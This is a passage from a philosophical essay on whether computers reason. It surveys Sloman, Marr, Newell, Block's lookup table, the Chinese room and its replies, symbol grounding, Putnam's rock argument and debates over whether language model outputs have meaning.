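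Deutsch could resist this conclusion by denying that progress in AI is progress in artificial general intelligence at all, as he did in a talk summarised in Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI*. By his definition, a program that lacks even one cognitive ability characteristic of people is not a general intelligence, and one that cannot choose its own goals presumably lacks such an ability. Current systems may fail this definition. He could less easily deny that they create explanations, the ability he considers most important, since a good proof of an open theorem explains why the theorem is true. He also expects that testing a program during its development would be counterproductive, and trusts that we will know a general intelligence when we see one. Without an agreed test, people can look at the same systems and keep disagreeing about whether anyone has found the program for general intelligence.

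## The view that reasoning belongs to the program and not to the machine

A laptop is equally universal with or without a chess program. People who hold this view conclude that universality is a property of the machine and reasoning is a property of the program running on it, so we have to look at the program to explain how a system reasons.

People who hold this view often hold a stronger one about minds, called *strong computationalism*. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) defines it as the claim that thinking is computation, so the same mind could exist in neurons or silicon chips. But someone who doubts that any program has a mind can still agree that the chess program, not the chip, explains the moves.

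### Sloman on the irrelevance of Turing machines

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, noticed that critics of AI tend to assume the field rests on the idea of Turing machines. Roger Penrose, for instance, explained Turing machines at length in a 1989 book to attack AI. When Sloman looked through several popular AI textbooks, he found that they hardly mentioned Turing machines.

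Sloman (2002), in *The irrelevance of Turing machines to artificial intelligence*, argued that computers descend from two kinds of machine, those that controlled physical processes, such as automatic looms, and those that carried out abstract operations, such as arithmetic. He thought engineers could have combined the two without Turing's mathematics, and that AI draws mostly on computers' ability to control things. He distinguished ballistic control, where a system can't correct an action once it has launched it (as in throwing a ball), from online control, where it adjusts the action as it goes (as in threading a needle). A Turing machine's rule table has no way to represent this difference.

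Sloman's main reason, given in slides for a 2003 talk, *The Irrelevance of Turing machines to AI*, is that a universal machine can run every program, a generality that people and animals may not have, whereas a biologist has to explain a particular collection of abilities. A Turing machine also does one thing at a time. In Sloman's sketch of a human-like system, alarms and three kinds of processes all run at once. Reactive processes respond to the surroundings, deliberative processes plan and explore "what if" possibilities, and reflective processes manage the others.

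Sloman had made a more basic complaint in *Beyond Turing Equivalence* (1996), that a computation, as mathematicians define it, need not be a process. INVERT's run on 110 is a sequence of five configurations, and that sequence exists as a mathematical object even if nobody runs the machine. A mind, however, needs parts that cause changes in one another. He proposed starting from systems with several sub-states that can vary independently and interact, some of them belief-like and some desire-like. For example, a robot might store an estimate of its battery level and a goal of reaching the window. Either can change without the other, and a low estimate can make the robot give up the goal.

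I think "irrelevant" is too strong a word for what Sloman showed. Universality is why he could try out such an architecture by writing software instead of building a new machine for each design. The blog post *biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) similarly argues that once a minimal general computing platform exists, software can in principle do anything hardware does, though often less efficiently. But Sloman was right that universality does not help anyone choose an architecture.

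### What the Church-Turing thesis leaves out

Dean Petters and Achim Jung (2024) developed this complaint into an argument about the Church-Turing thesis in *We should only look for the Computational Mind beyond the scope*. They accept the thesis but point out that it covers only what they call input-output computation, in which one finite string goes in at the start, nothing interrupts the work, and at most one finite string comes out.

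They list seven things that this picture omits: interaction, several processes running at once, processes that never end, real time, richer input such as sensor data, true randomness, and programs that inspect themselves. The simplest example is a program that keeps a memory between uses, so that it can count which questions come up most often and change its answers accordingly. The thesis has no term for the difference between this program and one that starts afresh each time. Similarly, a robot that turns its head changes what it will see next, which a program given a fixed list of pictures cannot do. *Are Minds Computable?* (2011) also identifies interaction as the crucial difference between Turing machines and minds, because a mind constantly processes information instead of computing one function and halting.

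Petters and Jung compare the thesis to a rule about bricks. Builders can use clay, concrete or stone because all bricks share the properties that building requires. But this does not make all houses equivalent, and knowing about bricks does not tell an architect how an arch will behave.

This is a good argument against explaining a mind by citing the thesis. It is a much weaker argument against machine reasoning. Petters and Jung say that their richer systems compute no functions beyond a Turing machine's, and that a Turing machine may be able to simulate the elementary steps. Suppose that a robot has received the signals s₁, s₂, …, sₜ since someone switched it on. If a program controls it, then its next action is

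aₜ = f(s₁, s₂, …, sₜ)

which is a function from strings to strings. A universal machine can compute f at every moment. It also has to get the signals, keep the history, and answer in time, and those are requirements on the whole device.

Self-inspection is the least convincing item on Petters and Jung's list. They observe that a Lisp program can detect whether it was called with 7 or with 3 + 4, while a Java method can't. But a universal machine can run a Lisp interpreter, and the Lisp program can then make this distinction, so here too the ability depends on the program.

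### Marr's levels and Newell's knowledge level

To say what a program contributes, we need to describe it without referring to the chip. The best-known scheme for doing this comes from David Marr, who studied vision. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), he wrote that we need to understand the central nervous system at four nearly independent levels, which he reduced to three in his book *Vision* (1982). His example was a cash register, and the University of Edinburgh's notes, *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, describe the example as follows.

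| Level | Question | Cash register |
|---|---|---|
| Computational theory | What does the system compute, and why? | Addition, with its laws (adding zero changes nothing, and order does not matter) |
| Representation and algorithm | How does it compute this? | Adding the lowest digits first and carrying when the sum exceeds 9 |
| Implementation | What physically does the work? | Wires and transistors |

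The laws of addition suit a shop because a customer should pay the same whichever item the cashier scans first. A register that worked in binary instead of decimal would be the same at Marr's computational level but different at his algorithmic level. In Marr's terms, universality means that the hardware level restricts the other two very little, apart from limits on speed and memory.

In *The Knowledge Level*, Allen Newell (1981) proposed a level above the program, where a system is described by its goals and by what it knows, without saying how it stores any of this. One law, the principle of rationality, then predicts what the system will do: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. If a chess program wants to win and knows that moving its rook gives checkmate, we can expect, without having read its code, that it will move the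 rook.

The prediction fails when a system does not work out what follows from its knowledge. The rules of chess determine whether each position is won, lost or drawn with best play, so a player who knew the rules and everything that follows from them would never make a mistake. Every real program that searches for its moves can miss something, and explaining a particular blunder requires looking below the knowledge level, at how far the program searched and what it ignored. A knowledge-level description also doesn't specify a method, so two programs can have the same goals and the same knowledge, in Newell's sense, and get their answers in completely different ways.

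### Two programs with the same answers

Suppose Ann is older than Ben, Ben is older than Cal, and Cal is older than Dee. We want a program that answers questions of the form "Is X older than Y?" There are 16 such questions, including ones like "Is Ann older than Ann?", and the answer to six of them is yes.

The first program, TABLE, stores all 16 answers. When asked whether Ann is older than Dee, it finds the entry for Ann and Dee and prints "yes".

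The second program, INFER, stores the three facts and one rule: if X is older than Y and Y is older than Z, then X is older than Z. It derives everything that follows from them and prints "no" if the statement it was asked about is not among the results. For Ann and Dee, it takes two steps.

1. Ann is older than Ben and Ben is older than Cal, so Ann is older than Cal.
2. Ann is older than Cal and Cal is older than Dee, so Ann is older than Dee.

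The programs compute the same function, so they are identical at Marr's computational level, but they differ at his algorithmic level. Turing-equivalent machines can also compute the same functions by different algorithms. *If a tree casts a shadow is it telling the time?* distinguishes what a Turing machine does from the class of functions that such machines can compute, and holds that the important part of the Church-Turing thesis is the programs one can write.

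If reasoning means drawing conclusions from premises, INFER reasons and TABLE does not. We can check this by deleting information from each program. If we delete the fact that Ben is older than Cal, INFER stops answering that Ann is older than Dee, because that answer depended on the fact. If we delete TABLE's entry for Ben and Cal, its answer about Ann and Dee stays the same, because none of its entries depends on any other.

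The difference also shows when a fact needs correcting. If Ann turns out to be the youngest, somebody has to replace one of INFER's facts with "Dee is older than Ann" but correct six of TABLE's entries.

A defender of TABLE can build a bigger table that takes the facts as part of the question. Four people can stand in 24 orders of age, which makes 24 × 16 = 384 entries. The new table again matches INFER on every question, if we also give INFER the facts as input. With ten people the table has about 363 million entries, while INFER still has one rule. So for any finite set of questions, some table gives the same answers as the program that reasons, and we can't tell the two apart by their answers alone.

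### Block's lookup machine

The philosopher Ned Block extended this to whole conversations in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He argued against the idea that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, whatever happens inside. He defended what he called psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it.

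Block considered every string of sentences that a typist could type in an hour. There are finitely many, so in principle a large team could list all those that read as conversations in which one party's replies are sensible. The team might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine then works like this:

1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the listed strings that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
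3. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence.
4. This continues until the hour is up.

The machine can respond sensibly to anything, but Block wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compared it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board, so his brilliant play is no evidence that he is brilliant.

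Block accepted that a machine could be intelligent without thinking as people do. He imagined Martians whose minds differ from ours as one engineer's design differs from another's. One design might apply rules of inference directly to English sentences, and another might translate the sentences into a logical notation first. He counted both as intelligent. He ruled out only some methods, and admitted he could not say much about the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires.

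### A table too big to build

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block estimated that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He also described a version that stores a tree with only one reply to each remark. If the interrogator types half the sentences, the tree still has about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

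Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what "intelligence" means, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. McDermott (2013) reports in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot answered in 2009 that Turing never offered a definition. They argued that he needed only the claim that any machine that does well at the imitation game in the actual world thinks, and Block's machine does not exist in the actual world.

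Both replies seem right to me. Block refuted the definition. But the size of the table means that when a real system holds a sensible conversation for an hour on any subject the interrogator chooses, we can be sure it isn't looking up complete conversations. Its behaviour is therefore evidence about its method, though not conclusive, since other tricks need less storage than a complete table. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords, was about two hundred lines long, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

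Newell and Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search. One could therefore add to the definition of intelligence that a system must respond sensibly without such an explosion. Block replied that this concedes his point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the system.

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, disputed the verdict on the machine itself. Programmers often speed up a program by calculating some of its answers in advance and storing them. Automatic transformations of this kind could in principle turn a program that modelled a human mind into Block's table, without any programmer thinking up replies. McDermott concluded that we should credit the optimised program with whatever mental states we credit to the original.

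I don't find this persuasive, at least for reasoning. We could produce TABLE by running INFER on all 16 questions and saving the results. Some reasoning would then have happened while INFER was running, and TABLE would be a record of it, much as a book of proofs records a mathematician's reasoning. McDermott is right, though, that the credit need not go to the programmers. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

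Block also considered a computer that calculates the paths of all the particles in your body and so predicts what you would type. He thought that this machine would not be intelligent either, because while you did philosophy, it would be computing trajectories to mimic you. If he is right, Deutsch's argument from physics gives us a program that has a person's answers and does not reason. But this case is much less clear than the table. If we deleted a memory from the simulated brain, the later answers that depended on it would change, as INFER's did. By that test the simulation has the structure of the person's reasoning, and Block offered little more than his opinion that it does not count.

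### One processor, a chess program and a theorem prover

Suppose one processor runs a chess program and a theorem prover. The operating system switches between them many times a second. At each switch it saves the processor's registers to memory and loads the values saved for the other program. The processor carries out the same kinds of instruction for both, such as adding, comparing and copying.

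If a processor alternates every millisecond between a chess program and a geometry program, and we call the processor the reasoner, then one reasoner is thinking about both subjects. Oddly, its thinking about chess never affects its thinking about geometry. If we move the chess program and all its data to another computer in the middle of a game, the game goes on as before, and the first processor keeps no trace of it. It seems more natural to say that the chess reasoner has moved.

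The reasoner can't be the program's text either. The same chess program can play two games at once, attacking in one and defending in the other, and a copy on an unused disk plays none. If anything reasons, it is a particular *run* of the program: the instructions together with their current data, while a processor carries them out. Computer scientists call something like this a virtual machine. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, as quoted in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025), wrote that some virtual machines can learn, forget, get bored and make mistakes. People don't normally describe a chip in these terms. Whether a run of a program can be about bishops at all is a separate question, and John Searle used his Chinese room argument to conclude that it can't.

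*Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* itself argues that brains do not support virtual machines in this sense. A computer stores programs in memory, separate from the processor, and finds them by numerical address. The paper holds that nervous systems have no such arrangement. If so, a person does not stand to a brain as a chess program does to a laptop, and we can't assume that the "software" in a head can be copied out. This does not affect the point about laptops. The computer scientist Peter Denning goes further in his 2026 book *Turing's Mistake*. According to the publisher's notice, *Expert suggests there is a fundamental flaw in 75-year quest*, he rejects the belief that human intelligence can exist without a body and therefore in software.

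### Eliasmith's objection

All of this assumes that we can separate what a system does from what it is made of. Functionalists about the mind assume the same. They define a mental state by its relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states, so different materials could have the same state. The usual argument for this is that minds are computational systems, that Turing machines completely describe any computational system, and that Turing machines are defined without mentioning any material. Chris Eliasmith (2002), in *The Myth of the Turing Machine*, argued that this depends on an ambiguity, because a mind is a physical thing that computes, and a Turing machine completely describes only the computation.

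A functionalist can reply that only the computation matters for thinking. Eliasmith had two answers, the first of which is about time. Two computers, Athlon Alan and Intel Alan, compute the same function, which decides whether an approaching object is a friend or a foe. Athlon Alan takes less than a second, while Intel Alan takes nearly ten minutes. If the object is a foe, Intel Alan may never finish, so the two don't have the same abilities.

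He supported this with a theorem of the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, which he took to show that two implementations are not usefully equivalent unless they are almost identical. The theorem does not show this, because it concerns the length of programs, not their speed. It is the theorem about interpreters from the first section, |p| + c. But emulation does take extra time, so the example still holds.

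His second answer is that physical things have too many descriptions. Suppose we find two adding machines, one made of silicon and one of water pipes, and don't know that their designers followed the same four-state rule table. If we start from atoms, we will get two enormously complicated descriptions that do not match. Suppose we also find Nala, which implements a rule table that somebody picked at random. Nala has so many possible descriptions that one of them will probably match the water adder's. Equivalence is too hard to find in the first case and too easy to find in the second, so it can't tell us which program an unfamiliar system, such as a brain, is running.

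The example of the two Alans shows that time matters, but we can include time in the description of the function. "Tell friend from foe within a second" still mentions no material, and any machine that is fast enough will satisfy it. Eliasmith's own proposal, to define cognitive systems partly by limits on time and complexity, seems to me to be functionalism with those limits added to the function.

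Nala is a harder case. Petters and Jung suggest that whether a physical system can match a computation depends on how complex the computation is, so one with interaction, concurrency and real time would be harder to find in every physical system than a simple adder. A more direct reply is to interfere again. We may find a description that matches Nala's states during one run to those of a machine adding 2 and 3. If Nala is not really adding, that description will fail when we give Nala 4 and 5, or change one of its states halfway through, and we will have to invent another. The water adder's description keeps working under the same tests. Experiments can therefore rule out most of the candidate descriptions, though some ambiguity remains because a real adder also satisfies many finer descriptions of its pipes and valves. We can also read a laptop's source code, but for a brain we have only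 the experiments.

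## The view that running a program is not reasoning about anything

INVERT carries out the same steps whether its 0s and 1s stand for dots or for votes. If a program never determines what its symbols stand for, then perhaps a computer that only runs programs never thinks about anything, however good its answers are. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) defends this view with the Chinese room thought experiment.

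Searle argued against a position he named strong AI, which holds that a computer with the right program literally understands things, and that the program explains how people understand them too. He had no objection to weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

### The Chinese room

Searle took his example from Roger Schank's group at Yale, which had written programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served a burned one, and storms out without paying. The story does not say whether he ate the hamburger, but people who are asked say he didn't. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, because they stored general information about restaurants.

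Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined doing the program's work himself.

1. People outside a locked room pass him a batch of Chinese writing. Then they pass him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to the first batch by their shapes.
2. They pass in a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to send back.
3. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and his replies answers. They call the rules a program.
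4. The rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that his replies look exactly like those of a native speaker.
5. They also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way.

To someone outside the room, Searle's Chinese answers are as good as his English ones, but he understands only the English. He concluded that Schank's computer understood nothing, because it had nothing more than he had when he followed the rules for Chinese.

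### Why the argument needs universality

This would be an argument about one group's programs if the man in the room could run only those. But a person with rules, paper and pencil is in effect a universal machine, as Turing had pointed out. "I can have any formal program you like," Searle wrote, "but I still understand nothing." His general argument is this:

1. Suppose that running some program P is enough for understanding Chinese, whatever runs it.
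2. A person who knows no Chinese can run P by hand, given enough paper and time.
3. That person would still not understand Chinese.
4. So running P is not enough, and the same goes for every other program.

Universality is the reason to believe step 2. The man can run any program, so nobody can escape the argument by writing a better one. Defenders of strong AI can hardly reject universality, because they rely on the idea that a program can run on any suitable hardware.

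Searle concluded only that nothing understands solely because it runs a certain program. He believed that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines, and he allowed that an artificial device with the same causal powers as a brain would think too. He also assumed that the room's answers were perfect, so his argument gives no reason to expect a computer to fail an exam in any subject.

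Searle treated this question as separate from whether a computer can simulate a brain. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he wrote that the answer to the latter is "obviously 'Yes'". But he argued that a simulation need not have the properties of what it simulates. For example, a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and simulated lactation produces no milk.

Other simulations do produce the real thing. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, notes that a program that composes in the style of Bach really writes music. Likewise, if a simulated mathematician printed a valid proof, it would be a valid proof. The main question is whether simulating understanding produces real understanding, as simulating a composer produces real music, or fails to, as simulating milk production yields no milk. Neither comparison settles it.

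### The system, the robot and the water pipes

Researchers at Berkeley replied that the man is only part of a system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and do the calculations in his head. The entire system would then be inside him, but he still would not understand a word of Chinese, so Searle thought that the system could not understand it either.

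That last step does not follow. A laptop running Linux can run a copy of Windows inside it, and some programs will work in Windows that don't work in Linux, although the same processor runs both. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, thinks of the room as a computer running two programs. The man's brain has one causal organisation and the marks on paper have another, and Chalmers expects a mind to go with each.

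Searle objected to a version of this reply. He said that the man's English side knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese side knows only that one squiggle follows another. But this assumes what he had to prove, because people who think the Chinese side understands would say that it knows about hamburgers too. He was right that they had not proved their view either. The systems reply therefore refutes his proof that no program is enough for understanding, but it doesn't show that any program is.

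A group at Yale suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle pointed out that this gives up the claim that a program is enough by itself, since the robot also needs the right connections to the world. He then imagined himself inside the robot, where some of the incoming Chinese symbols come from the camera and some of the outgoing ones move the legs. He would know none of this, and would understand no more than before. But the Yale group proposed that the connection to the camera makes the symbols be about what is in front of it, whether or not the man knows about the connection.

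The most ambitious proposal was to simulate every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle imagined replacing the nerves with water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and having the man open and close valves as the rule book directs. He thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding.

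Searle never said what gives the brain this power. He called it an empirical question, like whether some chemistry without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out an awkward consequence in a commentary published with the paper. If surgeons gradually replaced your brain cells with chips that pass on the same signals, you would go on talking exactly as before, but on Searle's view you would at some point stop meaning anything by what you said.

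### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

The robot reply needs an account of what a connection to the world must do to give symbols meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how a system's symbols could have meaning for the system itself, not just for the people who interpret them. He compared this to learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every definition is written in more Chinese characters. Scholars do decipher unknown scripts, but they already know another language when they start.

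Harnad's solution was to tie some symbols to things that are not symbols. The system would keep copies of the patterns that objects produce on its senses, and it would have innate and learned detectors for the features that members of a category share. Its basic symbols would name these categories, and it could define further symbols with strings of the form "An X is a Y that is Z". For example, anyone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the sentence "A zebra is a horse with stripes".

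The computer scientist William Rapaport, in *Syntactic Semantics*, argues that symbols can get their meaning from their relations to one another. Syntax concerns relations among symbols, and semantics concerns relations between symbols and what they mean. Rapaport puts the meanings inside the system too, so semantics also becomes a study of relations among symbols. When you learn the word "hamburger", for instance, your brain links its response to the word with its response to the sight of a hamburger, and both responses are inside your head. In his view, understanding one subject in terms of another eventually leads to a subject that you understand by knowing how its own parts are related.

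Rapaport's example is Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy. *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room* compares her early situation to the room and studies her belief that the key to her success was learning that "everything has a name". Jason Ford objected that Rapaport and Searle mean different things by "syntax" and "semantics", and Rapaport (2010) replied in *Yes, She Was!* that Ford had misunderstood the theory. Earlier, Jahren (1990) had argued in *Can semantics be syntactic?* that Rapaport's case against Searle convinces only people who already accept strong AI.

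Keller learned the word "water" while water ran over her hand. Rapaport can treat the feeling as one more internal symbol, but water caused it, and the man in Searle's room has nothing comparable. Relations among symbols can also fit more than one subject. The program INFER, which derived that Ann is older than Dee, would give the same answers if its four names stood for towns and "older than" meant "north of". Adding facts about birthdays and parents would rule out the towns, and a system with millions of connected facts might fit very few subjects other than the intended one. So relations among symbols could largely determine what the symbols are about, but if two subjects have exactly the same structure, the relations fit both equally well.

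### Whether a wall runs a word processor

The Chinese room argument assumes that the computer runs a program. By 1990 Searle thought even this assumption was mistaken, because nothing in physics makes an object a computer. People define a carburettor by its physical effects, so nobody can make one out of pigeons. But they define a computer by the 0s and 1s that someone assigns to its states, and Pylyshyn had written that trained pigeons could carry out a computation. By this definition, Searle argued, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program's structure.

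Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher who helped found functionalism and later turned against it, published a detailed proof of a similar claim in 1988. Chalmers explains it using a rock and Putnam's own example of a machine, which takes no input and alternates between two states, A and B. Radiation and gravity from the rock's surroundings keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Let s₁ be the range of states the rock passes through in the first minute after 12:00, s₂ the range in the second, and so on until 12:07.

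| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Machine | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

We can define a as "being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and b as "being in s₂, s₄ or s₆". The rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a while the machine goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The same method matches the rock to any other machine that takes no input. If that counts as running a program, and if running the right program is enough for having a mind, then rocks have minds.

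### Cause and counterfactuals

Chalmers replied that the rock does not follow the machine's rules. The rule "A is followed by B" means that the machine *would* go to B whenever it was in A, but the table above records only what the rock did on one occasion. If a lorry had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state that is not in the table. And if the machine also had a rule that takes C to D, which it did not use in those seven minutes, nothing in the rock would correspond to that rule. Chalmers therefore requires that, for every rule, an object in the physical state representing the rule's starting point would move to the physical state representing its result.

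Chalmers found that this requirement alone is too weak. An object meets it for *every* machine without input if the object contains a clock, which steps reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. He concluded that these machines are too simple to describe a mind, because each of their states can lead to only one other.

A machine with input can go from one state to several others, depending on what it receives, and the clock and dial do not do this. But Chalmers showed how to extend the construction to machines with input. Consider a device that prints 0 whatever number it receives, and another that works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 in either case. If we add a dial and a recorder of all past inputs to the first device, its states can be matched to those of the second, so it counts as an implementation of the prime tester. The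 problem is that this way of describing machines treats each state as a single unit with no parts.

Chalmers proposed describing states as made up of parts, such as the cells of a tape. Each part must correspond to its own region of the object, and the regions must affect one another as the program's rules require. To run INVERT on a three-bit tape, a wall would need a region for each cell. Changing one region from 1 to 0 would have to change what the wall later did there without affecting the other cells. No ordinary wall has such regions. An object could still meet these requirements without really running the program if every part recorded the whole history of all the parts, but an object with three parts would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after a hundred steps. Chalmers thinks an extra condition should exclude even such impossibly large objects, but he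 left open what it is.

Searle had already accepted that a stricter definition of computation could probably rule out the claim that a wall runs every program. As Preston points out, Searle thought it more fundamental that syntax always depends on an observer. We might find a natural object shaped like a chair, but it works as a chair only if somebody uses it as one. Similarly, he thought, we might find a pattern in the brain that matches a program, but it would be a computation only if somebody interpreted it as one.

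This concession gives defenders of machine reasoning most of what they need. If the pattern is really there, including its causal relations and what would happen in other circumstances, then anyone who thinks reasoning consists of such patterns doesn't need to decide whether to call them computations. Chalmers agrees that observers choose which of an object's many programs to describe, but holds that they don't choose whether a description fits. However, his account settles only which rules an object follows, not what its symbols are about.

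Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, responded to Chalmers with a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that for a limited time every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a given run of a program. If only the actual sequence matters, every open system counts as running the program for that time. The idea that only the actual sequence matters has some appeal for conscious experience. In a puzzle that Chalmers credits to Tim Maudlin, someone blocks a connection that a system is not using at the time, and it is hard to believe that this changes what the system is experiencing. The idea has less appeal for reasoning. A film of a chess game shows the right moves in the right order, but it does not play chess, because it would show the same moves whatever the opponent did.

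### Whether the words of language models refer to anything

Language models have made the dispute less hypothetical, because they learn mainly from text and answer in fluent sentences. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that these sentences have no literal meaning, because words need a speaker's intentions to have meaning and language models do not have the right intentions.

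Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the claim about intentions with examples. In one, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is a baseball bat. Most people would judge that she said something false, so her intention must have fixed what "bat" meant, even though her listeners would naturally have understood her differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, because marks and sounds mean nothing in themselves and a speaker has to adopt one set of conventions rather than another.

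Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which need not be meaningful units, and turns these into numbers. The network could process numbers that encode amino acids in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if a model has any intentions, they are intentions to predict the next token.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) make the opposing case, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss. Suppose Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it. Her only belief about him is wrong, but she still refers to him because she got his name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models get their words in the same way, because their training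 texts contain "forms with particular histories of meaningful use".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with a point from Saul Kripke, a founder of this theory of names. To borrow a name, one must intend to use it as others do, so someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" is not using the name to talk about the emperor. But the aardvark's owner has decided to depart from the usual use, while a model that continues the usual use has not. Mandelkern and Linzen think the necessary intention must be very slight, perhaps just to take part in a linguistic community. They see no clear argument that models have this intention or that models lack it.

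A language model starts with the same vector (a list of numbers) for "bat" whichever kind of bat the text is about. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that each layer of the network then adjusts the vector according to the surrounding words, so "bat" can end up with different vectors in a text about caves and a text about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are therefore wrong to say that the model encodes "bat" the same way in both. The sentence "A bat is stuck in the window" stays ambiguous on its own, but it is ambiguous to a human reader too.

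Millière and Buckner also warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that because developers train a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people do other things too.

None of this shows that the vectors are about bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still say that any set of vectors has many possible interpretations, the difficulty Rapaport faced. Whether the vectors are about bats depends on what gives words meaning, and the main theories give different answers. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) distinguishes theories that base meaning on a word's role in inferences from theories that base it on reference to things, and asks whether reference depends on causes inside or outside the system.

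| Where words get their meaning | Verdict on a language model's words |
|---|---|
| Their role in inferences | Meaningful, to the extent that the model makes the right inferences with them |
| Their history in a community | Meaningful, unless borrowing a word takes an intention that models lack |
| The speaker's intentions | Meaningless, unless the model has such intentions |
| Detectors for things in the world | Ungrounded if the model learned only from text, perhaps partly grounded if it also learned from images |
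| The causal powers of brains | Meaningless, unless the hardware has the same powers |

*Understanding without Consciousness* (2026) argues that part of the disagreement arose because Searle confused grasping meaning with being conscious of it. This has some merit, because the evidence that nothing in the room understands Chinese is that the man is not aware of what the symbols mean. A theory that allows understanding without awareness would need other evidence to reach that conclusion.

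Nonzero's newsletter article *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that "syntax but no semantics" was arguably true of the programs that Searle examined but is not true of today's models. Universality makes this harder to defend, because the man in Searle's room can run a language model too. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights and does roughly one multiplication and one addition with each of them for every token it produces. At one operation a second, the man would need about 11,000 years to produce a single token. Searle's argument allows him unlimited time, but this slowness is a reason to be less sure of an intuition that comes from picturing a man with a rule book.

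### What evidence could decide

Better answers from a program cannot refute Searle's argument, because he assumed perfect answers. He did think that behaviour is some evidence of thought. He wrote that if a robot behaved just like a person, we would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to suppose that it had thoughts about things, until we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. So the dispute is about what we should conclude once we know the mechanism.

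Experiments on a model's internal activity can test several claims in the dispute. Millière and Buckner describe a 2022 study in which researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity. The model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects, so it must have been using that information. Researchers could similarly look for separate internal states for the two kinds of bat, swap one for the other, and see whether the model then writes about wood instead of wings. If it did, that would count against the claim that nothing inside a model determines which bat it is writing about. Training records would also show whether a model learned a word from text alone or together with pictures of the thing.

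No such experiment can show whether these internal states and connections are *enough* for a model's words to be about bats. Searle would regard every state that researchers found as more syntax, while a functionalist would regard the right collection of them as understanding, and both would expect the same measurements. Replacing a person's neurons with chips would not settle the question either, since the person would say the same things afterwards whether Searle or the functionalist was right. To test Searle's claim about the causal powers of brains, we would need a sign that words are about something that doesn't depend on behaviour or internal organisation, and nobody has proposed one that both sides accept.

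Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, thinks that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a model to be intelligent, and that passing a Turing test is irrelevant to the social and moral problems of taking its output at face value. A patient can check a model's medical advice without a theory of meaning. But some practical questions depend on whether a model's output is about anything. To lie, for example, a speaker has to mean something they believe to be false. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model cannot lie to people, though it can still mislead them.

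## The view that people can do what no program can

Searle accepted that a computer could give perfect answers and denied only that it understood them. Other critics think a computer's answers must fall short, because people can settle questions that no program can. If they are right, the argument from physics has a false premise. Either a person's reasoning is not purely the work of a physical system, or the brain does something a universal machine cannot simulate.

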